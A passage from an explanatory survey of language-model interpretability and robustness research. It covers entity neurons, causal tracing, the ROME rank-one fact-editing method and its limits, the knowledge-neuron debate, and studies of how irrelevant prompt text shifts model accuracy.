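apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with z values of 10 and 12 on two prompts has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so S = 121. A neuron with values of 20 and 2 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 9, so S is only about 13. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate for that entity.

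For 99% of the 200 well-known entities tested this way in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024 with 28 layers, the top neuron was in one of the first six layers. Misspellings of "Barack Obama" usually led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. Likewise, the FBI's full name led to the same neuron as its abbreviation, and the word for Paris in other languages led to the same neuron as "Paris".

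Two experiments tested whether the neurons matter for recall. In the first, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. This reverses the neuron's effect, which is more drastic than switching it off. With a factor of −3, a normalised score for recall about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect.

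In the second experiment, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", set the activation at that position to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity neuron. For the question "Who is the spouse of X?", activating Obama's neuron should make the model answer with his wife's name. They tested 109 questions for which the correct answer was among the model's five most probable tokens when the name was present. Activating the right neuron put the answer back among the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron or none. They chose the best of several activation strengths for each entity, so 63.3% may be an overestimate.

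A neuron adds the same vector whatever the question is, and only the vector's strength changes. A single neuron therefore cannot contain separate answers about Obama's wife, birthplace and party. It more likely identifies Obama so that later layers can supply the facts, which would fit the three stages of recall.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 69 entities failed the suppression test, including Berlin, Italy, California, Mark Twain and George Washington. Paris, London and Abraham Lincoln passed. People passed less often (26 of 48) than places (56 of 82). All 16 entities whose top neuron was in the first layer failed, including "Doctor Who", "Back to the Future" and "It". The only two entities whose top neuron was outside the first six layers, the titles "Power" and "Saw", also failed.

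Some neurons may respond to a word rather than an entity. Atlético de Madrid has the same top neuron as Madrid, Helen of Troy the same as Troy, and the Empire of Japan the same as Japan. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers measured activation at the last token. A neuron that responds to the word "Madrid" could therefore score highly for both the football club and the city.

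The evidence is also weaker in other model families. This table shows how many of the 200 entities passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed a test in which the researchers activated up to five neurons:

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

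The other models may encode an entity's identity across many neurons, which a search for the single most consistent neuron would miss. All 200 entities are popular, so the results provide little evidence about rare facts, which models recall least reliably.

### Does the pattern hold in other kinds of model?

The subject's last token has a special role in left-to-right models, because it is the first position with access to the whole name. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masked tokens after the prompt and fills them in over several steps. Every position can use the words on both sides of it, so the model could assemble information about the Space Needle at any token of the name, or at the masked position itself.

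Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied causal tracing to two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and to a left-to-right model of similar size for each. To compare models with different probabilities, they measured the share of the lost probability that a restoration recovers:

100 × (P restored − P corrupted) ÷ (P clean − P corrupted)

If the correct answer has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 25% in the restored run, the restoration recovers 30% of the loss.

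Both diffusion models had the same early site as the left-to-right models, in the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Switching off MLP layers at that token also pointed to the early and middle layers. LLaDA is the better evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the site. The peak was weaker and more spread out in both diffusion models than in the left-to-right models, even when Park and Jo compared only facts to which the paired models gave similar probabilities.

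Results for the Qwen family conflict. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models, but reports that Qwen-type models depend more on attention to recall facts. Park and Jo also found that early attention has an effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Dream, but a smaller one than the MLP layers have. The clearest entity neurons are also in the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Both kinds of layer may be necessary, with attention combining the tokens of a name and MLP layers adding what the model knows about the entity. Disrupting either would then damage recall, and how important each appears would depend on how the experiment disrupts it.

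## Do these methods find where a fact is stored?

If a fact sits in a particular layer, changing the parameters of that layer should change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this test to support their conclusions from causal tracing, which disrupts the subject of a prompt with noise and then restores activations. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one fact by changing one matrix in one MLP layer.

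### The rank-one edit

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the pattern of activations across the whole layer at the last token of the subject. The value Wk is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream at that token.

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first runs the model on the name after 50 short random texts and averages the activations to get the key. It then searches for a value v that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A penalty discourages values that change what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". The last step changes W so that the key produces the new value:

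W′ = W + (v − Wk) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The difference v − Wk is the desired output minus the current one. C is a matrix computed from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it records which parts of a key are usually active. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out, the added term is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so the edit has rank one. For any key, the edit can shift the layer's output only along the direction v − Wk.

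In a two-dimensional example, the first number of a value favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0), let the key for the Space Needle be (1, 1), and let the wanted value be (0, 3). The present output is (3, 0), so the difference is (−3, 3). Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first number of a key is usually larger than the second. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, so the row vector is (0.2, 0.8). The edit adds the rows (−0.6, −2.4) and (0.6, 2.4) to W. The table shows the effect on the Space Needle and on another Seattle landmark, with and without C:

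| Subject and key | Output before | Output after the edit | Output if the edit ignored C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Pike Place Market (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.5) |

Both edits make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, but the edit without C would make it place the market there too. C makes the edit depend less on the parts of the key that other subjects use most.

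Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false facts that a model considers unlikely before the edit. After each of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer was almost always more likely than the true one, including on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and carried over to rephrased prompts best at around layer 18, close to the peak of the average causal trace. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

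A single edit can also ruin a model. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for inspecting edits. When the researchers used it to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Earlier researchers had found that this happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because the denominator in ROME's update formula then takes an abnormal value and the update becomes enormous. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.

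### The traced layer hardly predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts from CounterFact that it completed correctly. For each fact they ran a causal trace and then tried ROME at nine different layers, including the first and the last. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

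rewrite score = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 0.9.

The tracing effect at a layer was a poor predictor of how easily a fact could be rewritten there. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Edits in layers 4–9 easily changed many facts whose strongest traces were in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

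Rewrite scores averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored edits on rephrased prompts or neighbouring subjects. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero. The high scores also mean that ROME can rewrite a fact almost anywhere in the network.

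Inserting a false fact may be the wrong task to compare with causal tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. In the task designed to be most like tracing, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the true answer anyway. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. Even in the task most like tracing, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

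### Influence, storage and ease of editing

The mismatch is surprising only if we assume that a part of the network that influences an answer also stores the fact and is a good place to edit it. We need separate evidence that the part influences the answer, that it stores the fact, and that it is a good place to edit the fact.

Causal tracing measures which activations influence the answer, but not where the fact is stored, because a restored activation may carry information that earlier layers retrieved. To show that a layer stores the fact, an experiment has to trace the information to that layer's own parameters. Meng and colleagues' test with corrupted MLP outputs came closer to this, but it pointed only to a broad band of layers. A layer is a good place to edit if changing it produces the new answer and leaves other answers unchanged, whether or not it stored the original fact.

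Hase and colleagues propose that editing a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change the model's answer, because the edit overrides what five or ten other layers have contributed. Suppose layers 5 to 10 each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle" and layer 17 adds nothing. An edit in layer 17 that adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" will change the answer, although layer 17 contained no part of the old fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so. They did not test this explanation, and they note a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters.

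Hase and colleagues object to treating a successful edit as proof that causal tracing has found where a fact is stored. They do not reject tracing itself. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Several routes to the same fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

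The search begins with an operation called locking, which copies the activations for "Angela Merkel" after a chosen layer into the same positions in all higher layers. Those layers can then no longer change how the model represents her. The rest of the prompt goes through the network as usual. The name needs no further processing after the earliest layer at which it can be locked with the model still answering "German".

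Another operation, isolating, tests which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. The program feeds the embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. The skipped layers receive activations from the Bill Gates run, so any information they pass to later tokens concerns the wrong person. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were not necessary.

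The program builds the path one jump at a time, starting from the embedding and looking for the longest jump that preserves the right answer. In the example, a jump to layer 5 makes the model answer "English" instead of "German", but a jump to layer 4 works, so the search continues from there. It stops when locking the latest output is enough to produce "German".

To find an alternative path for the same fact, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer found through locking. The table gives their results, with layers numbered from zero and path lengths that include the embedding:

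| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main path: average last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main path: average length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path: average length | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Retrieving most facts required several layers. Paths in Qwen often skipped layers, but two thirds of the main paths in Llama used every layer up to their end, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one still gave the right answer.

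The output of a path's last layer was often not enough alone. When Hochman and colleagues supplied that output to all higher layers but used activations from the other person's run everywhere below, Llama failed on 44.5% of the main paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In these cases, later tokens also depended on information from the earlier steps. Replacing the representation from the path's last layer onwards made both models fail more than 99% of the time.

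Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the results of Hase and colleagues. If an answer requires several transformations of the name, an edit can succeed at any necessary step, including one that only reshapes information from elsewhere. This is plausible, but they did not edit any facts or test GPT-J. ROME also succeeded at layer 25 of GPT-J. If that model finishes processing names as early as Llama does, layer 25 is not a necessary step, and an edit there would have to override an answer the model has already assembled.

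The alternative paths show what a model can do when an experiment forces it to skip layers, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it may never use them in a normal run. The location of these paths also depends on the method. When the researchers gave skipped layers a copy of Merkel's earlier representation instead of data about Gates, the main paths barely changed, but the average end of the alternative paths in Llama moved from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73. Their search tried only a small share of the possible combinations of layers, so it may have missed other paths.

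The result of a causal trace can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

Rewording moved the traced layer for the Space Needle from 18 to 14. These are a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues call for a proper investigation. The traces usually fell in the same general region of the network, which is compatible with the averages Meng and colleagues reported. But if a fact stays in one place while its trace moves by eight layers, a single trace cannot identify the layer that stores it.

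### The case against knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues made a more precise claim than Meng and colleagues, linking each fact to about four neurons in BERT. But editing facts through these neurons worked poorly. When Meng and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They used BLiMP sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. In BERT, one neuron scored highly for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". The search found as few neurons for grammar as for facts, and in the same upper layers. Finding a small group of neurons is therefore not special evidence about factual knowledge.

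Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "both" and "several" less probable, as expected of a neuron for grammatical number. But it also made "scattered" less probable. That word occurs more often with plural nouns but can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". So the neuron seems to track which words often occur together. Changing the selected neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

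This conclusion goes further than the evidence. An MLP layer could hold both facts and grammar, so finding grammar there does not show that facts are stored elsewhere. Niu and colleagues also call something "knowledge" only if it survives rewording and logical inversion, so the dispute is partly about terminology. Their stronger point is that a neuron can shift probabilities noticeably while the rest of the network still determines the answer.

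A result in *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) seems more damaging to these methods. Balogh scored the neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 20 factual prompts, then set the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero. The probability of the right answer rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, and by 8.0 percentage points on average, when it should have fallen if these neurons stored the fact. Many of the same neurons were also in the top 20 for nearly every prompt. Balogh argues that they push the model towards common words such as "the", and that removing them raises the probability of an answer that attention has already supplied.

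This result is not decisive. The score is defined so that removing any one neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. The rise in probability probably comes from removing 20 neurons together, or from a ranking that includes negative scores. Balogh examined only the last layer of one small model, and the answer may already be nearly complete by that layer. Balogh also leaves open whether BERT behaves the same way.

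Dai and colleagues showed that the selected neurons influence BERT's answers, but the claim that these neurons contain the fact has much less support. There is better evidence for the coarser claim that the early and middle layers do most of the processing that turns a name into information about the person or thing it names. Causal tracing, switching off MLP layers, and locking all support this claim in several families of models.

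### Facts that should change along with the edit

If Lionel Messi moves to a new football team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark to measure them, RippleEdits. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what the edited model should then know, and how often ROME passed each kind of test on GPT-2 XL:

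| Test | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 26.5% |
| Two steps, starting from the edited fact | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9% |
| Two steps, ending with the edited fact | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Unrelated property of the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

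Another test used a different name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy was at least 86.8% for every method and model, so the edits did carry over to aliases.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only questions whose original answers the model had known, so failed edits and gaps in the model's earlier knowledge do not explain the low scores. Averaged over all the tests, the editing methods' accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model. The methods did especially badly on logical consequences when the subject was well known. On GPT-J, ROME passed 53.8% of these tests for randomly sampled subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, possibly because more facts depend on each popular subject.

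The models could often draw the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question, without changing the parameters. This beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX. The usual problem is therefore that an edit does not make the new fact available for further reasoning, not that the model cannot reason with it. ROME chooses the new value to produce one answer to one prompt, and this does not ensure that later layers can use the answer to look up something else.

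Edits also disturb related facts without correcting them. In 200 sampled failures of ROME on LLaMA, the model kept its old answer only 20.5% of the time. It gave an evasive reply such as "unknown" in 45% of the failures, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

Niu and colleagues found similar failures with reversed facts and synonyms. After they changed the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in one direction only.

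ROME could edit the right place and still fail in these ways. A model may have learned "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" as separate associations, which would fit the reversal curse. Changing one association at its true location would then leave the other intact. But the failures do show that an edit can change a model's answer without changing everything the model knows about the fact.

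A 2026 example suggests that a model also processes an edited fact differently from one it learned in training. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" and read the most probable next token from the residual stream after each of its 48 layers. In the original model, "South", the beginning of "South Africa", became the most probable token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the most probable token at layer 24. Editing layer 7, where a causal trace located the fact, gave a similar result, so the choice of layer does not explain the early appearance of the new answer in this case.

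## How much does irrelevant text change a model's answers?

Unlike an edit, irrelevant text in the prompt can change a model's answer without changing its parameters. The earliest tests of this on pretrained models added a single word to a question. Recent tests put thousands of meaningless words before questions to large commercial models, and show that a model's average score can hide much of the effect.

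### One misleading word

In psychology, "priming" is the influence of one stimulus on the response to the next. Someone who has just seen the word "dog" may be more likely to say "wolf" when asked to name an animal. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT-large for a similar effect by putting a wrong answer and a question mark in front of queries from the LAMA fill-in tests. For "Birds can ___", BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 61% and "talk" about 6%. For "Talk? Birds can ___", it gave "talk" 82% and "fly" 8%.

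They used only queries that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its precision started at 100%. The table shows by how many percentage points it fell with different kinds of added word:

| Added text | Example | Birthplaces | Many-to-one relations in T-REx | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer | Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___ | 11.7 | 22.1 | 52.1 |
| Answer to another query about the same relation | Somalia? Munich is located in ___ | 44.7 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
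| Wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | Prussia? Munich is located in ___ | 99.5 | 59.9 | 82.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? "This is great." […] Munich is located in ___ | 98.4 | 41.2 | 70.6 |

A plausible wrong answer placed before the query lowered BERT's accuracy far more than a random one, and much of the drop remained when 20 sentences separated the wrong answer from the query. Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT may not have learned facts at all, and may mostly match the prompt to similar sentences in its training text. But in their examples, BERT often still ranked the right answer near the top. After "Cicero? Platonism is named after ___", its second choice was "Plato", so it seems more likely that BERT failed to retrieve the fact than that it never learned it.

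A one-word question before a statement is also odd, and a reader might take "Prussia?" as a suggestion. Kassner and Schütze also give a more natural example, in which BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

### One irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem

It is easier to be sure that a sentence doesn't affect the answer when the question is an arithmetic problem. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one such sentence to school problems from the GSM8K collection. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

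OpenAI's Codex model was tested on 100 problems that at least one of the prompting methods studied could solve. When the prompt included a worked example with intermediate steps, Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was on another topic, such as somebody's shoe size. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference.

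Codex sometimes made a mistake without using the irrelevant number in its calculation. In another problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. Codex correctly answered $48. When the problem also mentioned that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months, Codex multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, leaving out the fact that each bar lasts two months. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, likewise found that irrelevant content affects both the choice of steps and the accuracy of the arithmetic.

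Shi and colleagues also report that, with the basic prompts, Codex solved every version of at most 18% of the problems. This is a strict measure, because each problem had about 40 versions in the test. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the added text harder to dismiss. In one problem from their GSM-NoOp test, Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of problems that five models solved with and without such additions. The problems without additions are GSM8K problems with new names and numbers.

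| Model | Ordinary problems | With an irrelevant addition |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report drops of up to 65% and conclude that these models cannot reason formally and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training text, but the errors are not enough to establish this. School problems seldom include unnecessary information, so a solver has some reason to assume that the small kiwis matter. Another item asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might also wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. People who can reason make such errors too, and Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the scores of children and even adults.

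### When gains hide losses

Kassner and Schütze started with questions that BERT already answered correctly, and Shi and colleagues with problems that Codex nearly always solved, so they could rarely, if ever, observe irrelevant text turning a wrong answer into a right one. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did not select questions this way and found that such gains often cancel out the losses.

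Their irrelevant text consists of strings of random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk". They generated 10,000 of these strings, leaving out any that are too common in English, and combined them into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They then put each context in front of a question as a separate message. The 1,690 questions came from four tests:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.
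- GPQA-Diamond has difficult multiple-choice questions in science.
- Humanity's Last Exam has open-ended questions at the limit of expert knowledge.
- SimpleQA Verified has closed-book questions about obscure facts.

Eight models each answered every question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts. Six answered without thinking, and the other two, whose thinking cannot be turned off, used the lowest thinking setting.

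For each question i, the change in accuracy is

Δᵢ = average accuracy with the ten contexts − accuracy without a context

Instability is the average size of this change, ignoring its sign:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) ÷ n

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the tenth of the questions that lost the most. An invented test with two questions shows how these measures differ from the change in average accuracy:

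| | Without context | With context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| Question B | 30% | 80% | +50 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Average accuracy stays at 60%, even though instability is (50 + 50) ÷ 2 = 50 points. A tenth of two questions is less than one question, so we take the worse of the two as the tail. Worst-tail degradation is then also 50 points.

The next table gives the most extreme result for each model on any of the four tests, in percentage points. The results in the three columns may therefore come from different tests.

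| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

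GPT-5.5 was the most stable model overall. Its average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points, but on GPQA its worst-affected tenth of questions lost 12.2 points on average. For Mistral Large 3, the worst-affected tenth lost 53.2 points, which would take a question from 80% correct to 27%. Some models' average accuracy also changed more, with DeepSeek V4 Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA Verified and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA.

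Accuracy on most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the 10% of questions that gained the most accuracy and the 10% that lost the most together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. A low score on either measure can also mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1 looks stable on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered only 3.8% of those questions correctly even without the irrelevant text.

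### How much of this is chance?

A model that samples its answers will give different ones to the same prompt. If it has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy across two sets of 20 answers to identical prompts will typically differ by about 16 percentage points. These chance differences cancel out when changes in accuracy are averaged, but they inflate instability, which ignores whether accuracy rose or fell. They inflate worst-tail degradation even more, because choosing the questions with the largest losses also selects those where accuracy fell by chance.

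Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how large both measures would be if the contexts had no effect. They simulated answers with and without a context by drawing both sets from the same real answers given without a context, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then subtracted the simulated averages to get the figures for instability and worst-tail degradation in the table. On GPQA, chance was expected to account for 16.8 of GPT-5.5's 28.9 uncorrected points of worst-tail degradation, and for 5.3 of gpt-oss-120b's 6.6 uncorrected points of instability.

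A separate check used half of the answers to find the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the losses, so that bad luck in the selection could not inflate the measured losses. The losses were 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral Large 3, slightly more than the corrected figures. These estimates are imprecise because the worst-affected tenth of GPQA contains only 19 questions. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 6.9 to 24.4 points.

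### Which questions change?

Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare correct and incorrect answers by GPT-5.4 to questions whose accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the context were calculation mistakes. On SimpleQA Verified, 96% were wrong facts. Asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, GPT-5.4 correctly said Liverpool in one answer without the context, but said Napoli in one with it. The context was random letters, which contain no information about football, and the model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the context must have affected recall. A closed-book score therefore depends partly on irrelevant text in the prompt.

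Other answers improved with a context. GPT-5.4 was asked which vowel among ten options lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which isn't a vowel, in an answer without a context, but correctly chose E in an answer with one. On MMLU-Pro, 21% of the errors that disappeared when a context was added came from solving the wrong problem in this way, compared with 6% of the errors that appeared.

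Irrelevant text that has some connection with the question can help the model answer it. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". When a sentence about the language of Russia came first, the model favoured "Spanish", presumably because the sentence showed what kind of answer the prompt called for. Random letters cannot give such a hint. They also have almost no overlap with the questions and answers, so contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt, is unlikely to fully explain the losses.

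Irrelevant text affects different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. On average, two models shared about eight of the 50 MMLU-Pro questions on which each lost most, compared with five expected by chance. Random variation in the answers can hide a real correlation, but probably not enough to reduce it to zero. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as at least 0.22.

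It is hard to predict from a question alone whether a context will change a model's answer. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. GPT-5.4's uncertainty was a better guide, since its answers tended to change more on questions it got right only some of the time. But the correlation was modest (0.21), and uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

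Random letters are an artificial distraction, so Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens, unrelated web pages, and earlier questions and answers from the same test. All of these made GPT-5.4 unstable. Earlier questions and answers had the largest effect, which is relevant to ordinary use because a long conversation also puts old questions and answers before each new question. The different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA Verified.

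A model's average accuracy can rise during training while its answers become less stable. The later training that turned Gemma 4 12B from a pretrained model into an assistant raised its accuracy on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also raised its worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points. In Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released versions from many points in its training, instability emerged during pretraining and rose substantially when the developers trained the model on example conversations.

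### Is it the text or the length?

Adding 10,000 meaningless tokens to a prompt changes both its content and its length, but a long context is not necessary for an effect. Ten tokens of random letters made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 measurably unstable. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Longer contexts also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes at ten tokens correlated at 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only at 0.08 with those at 10,000.

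In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded prompts with blank space to isolate the effect of length. They split each problem into the question and the evidence needed to answer it, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding. One problem gives x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46, and asks for x₃. The model answered 146 without padding. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it computed that x₂ equals 100, then responded that it did not have the value of x₂ and could not answer.

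They compared several kinds of padding. Essays by the investor Paul Graham add both length and content. Spaces add length with very little content. In the most extreme condition, they masked the padding, which means that attention heads could not read from it at all. Masked padding cannot pass on any content, and its only effect is to put the question further from the evidence. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each:

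| Padding | Adding three of 50 listed numbers | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
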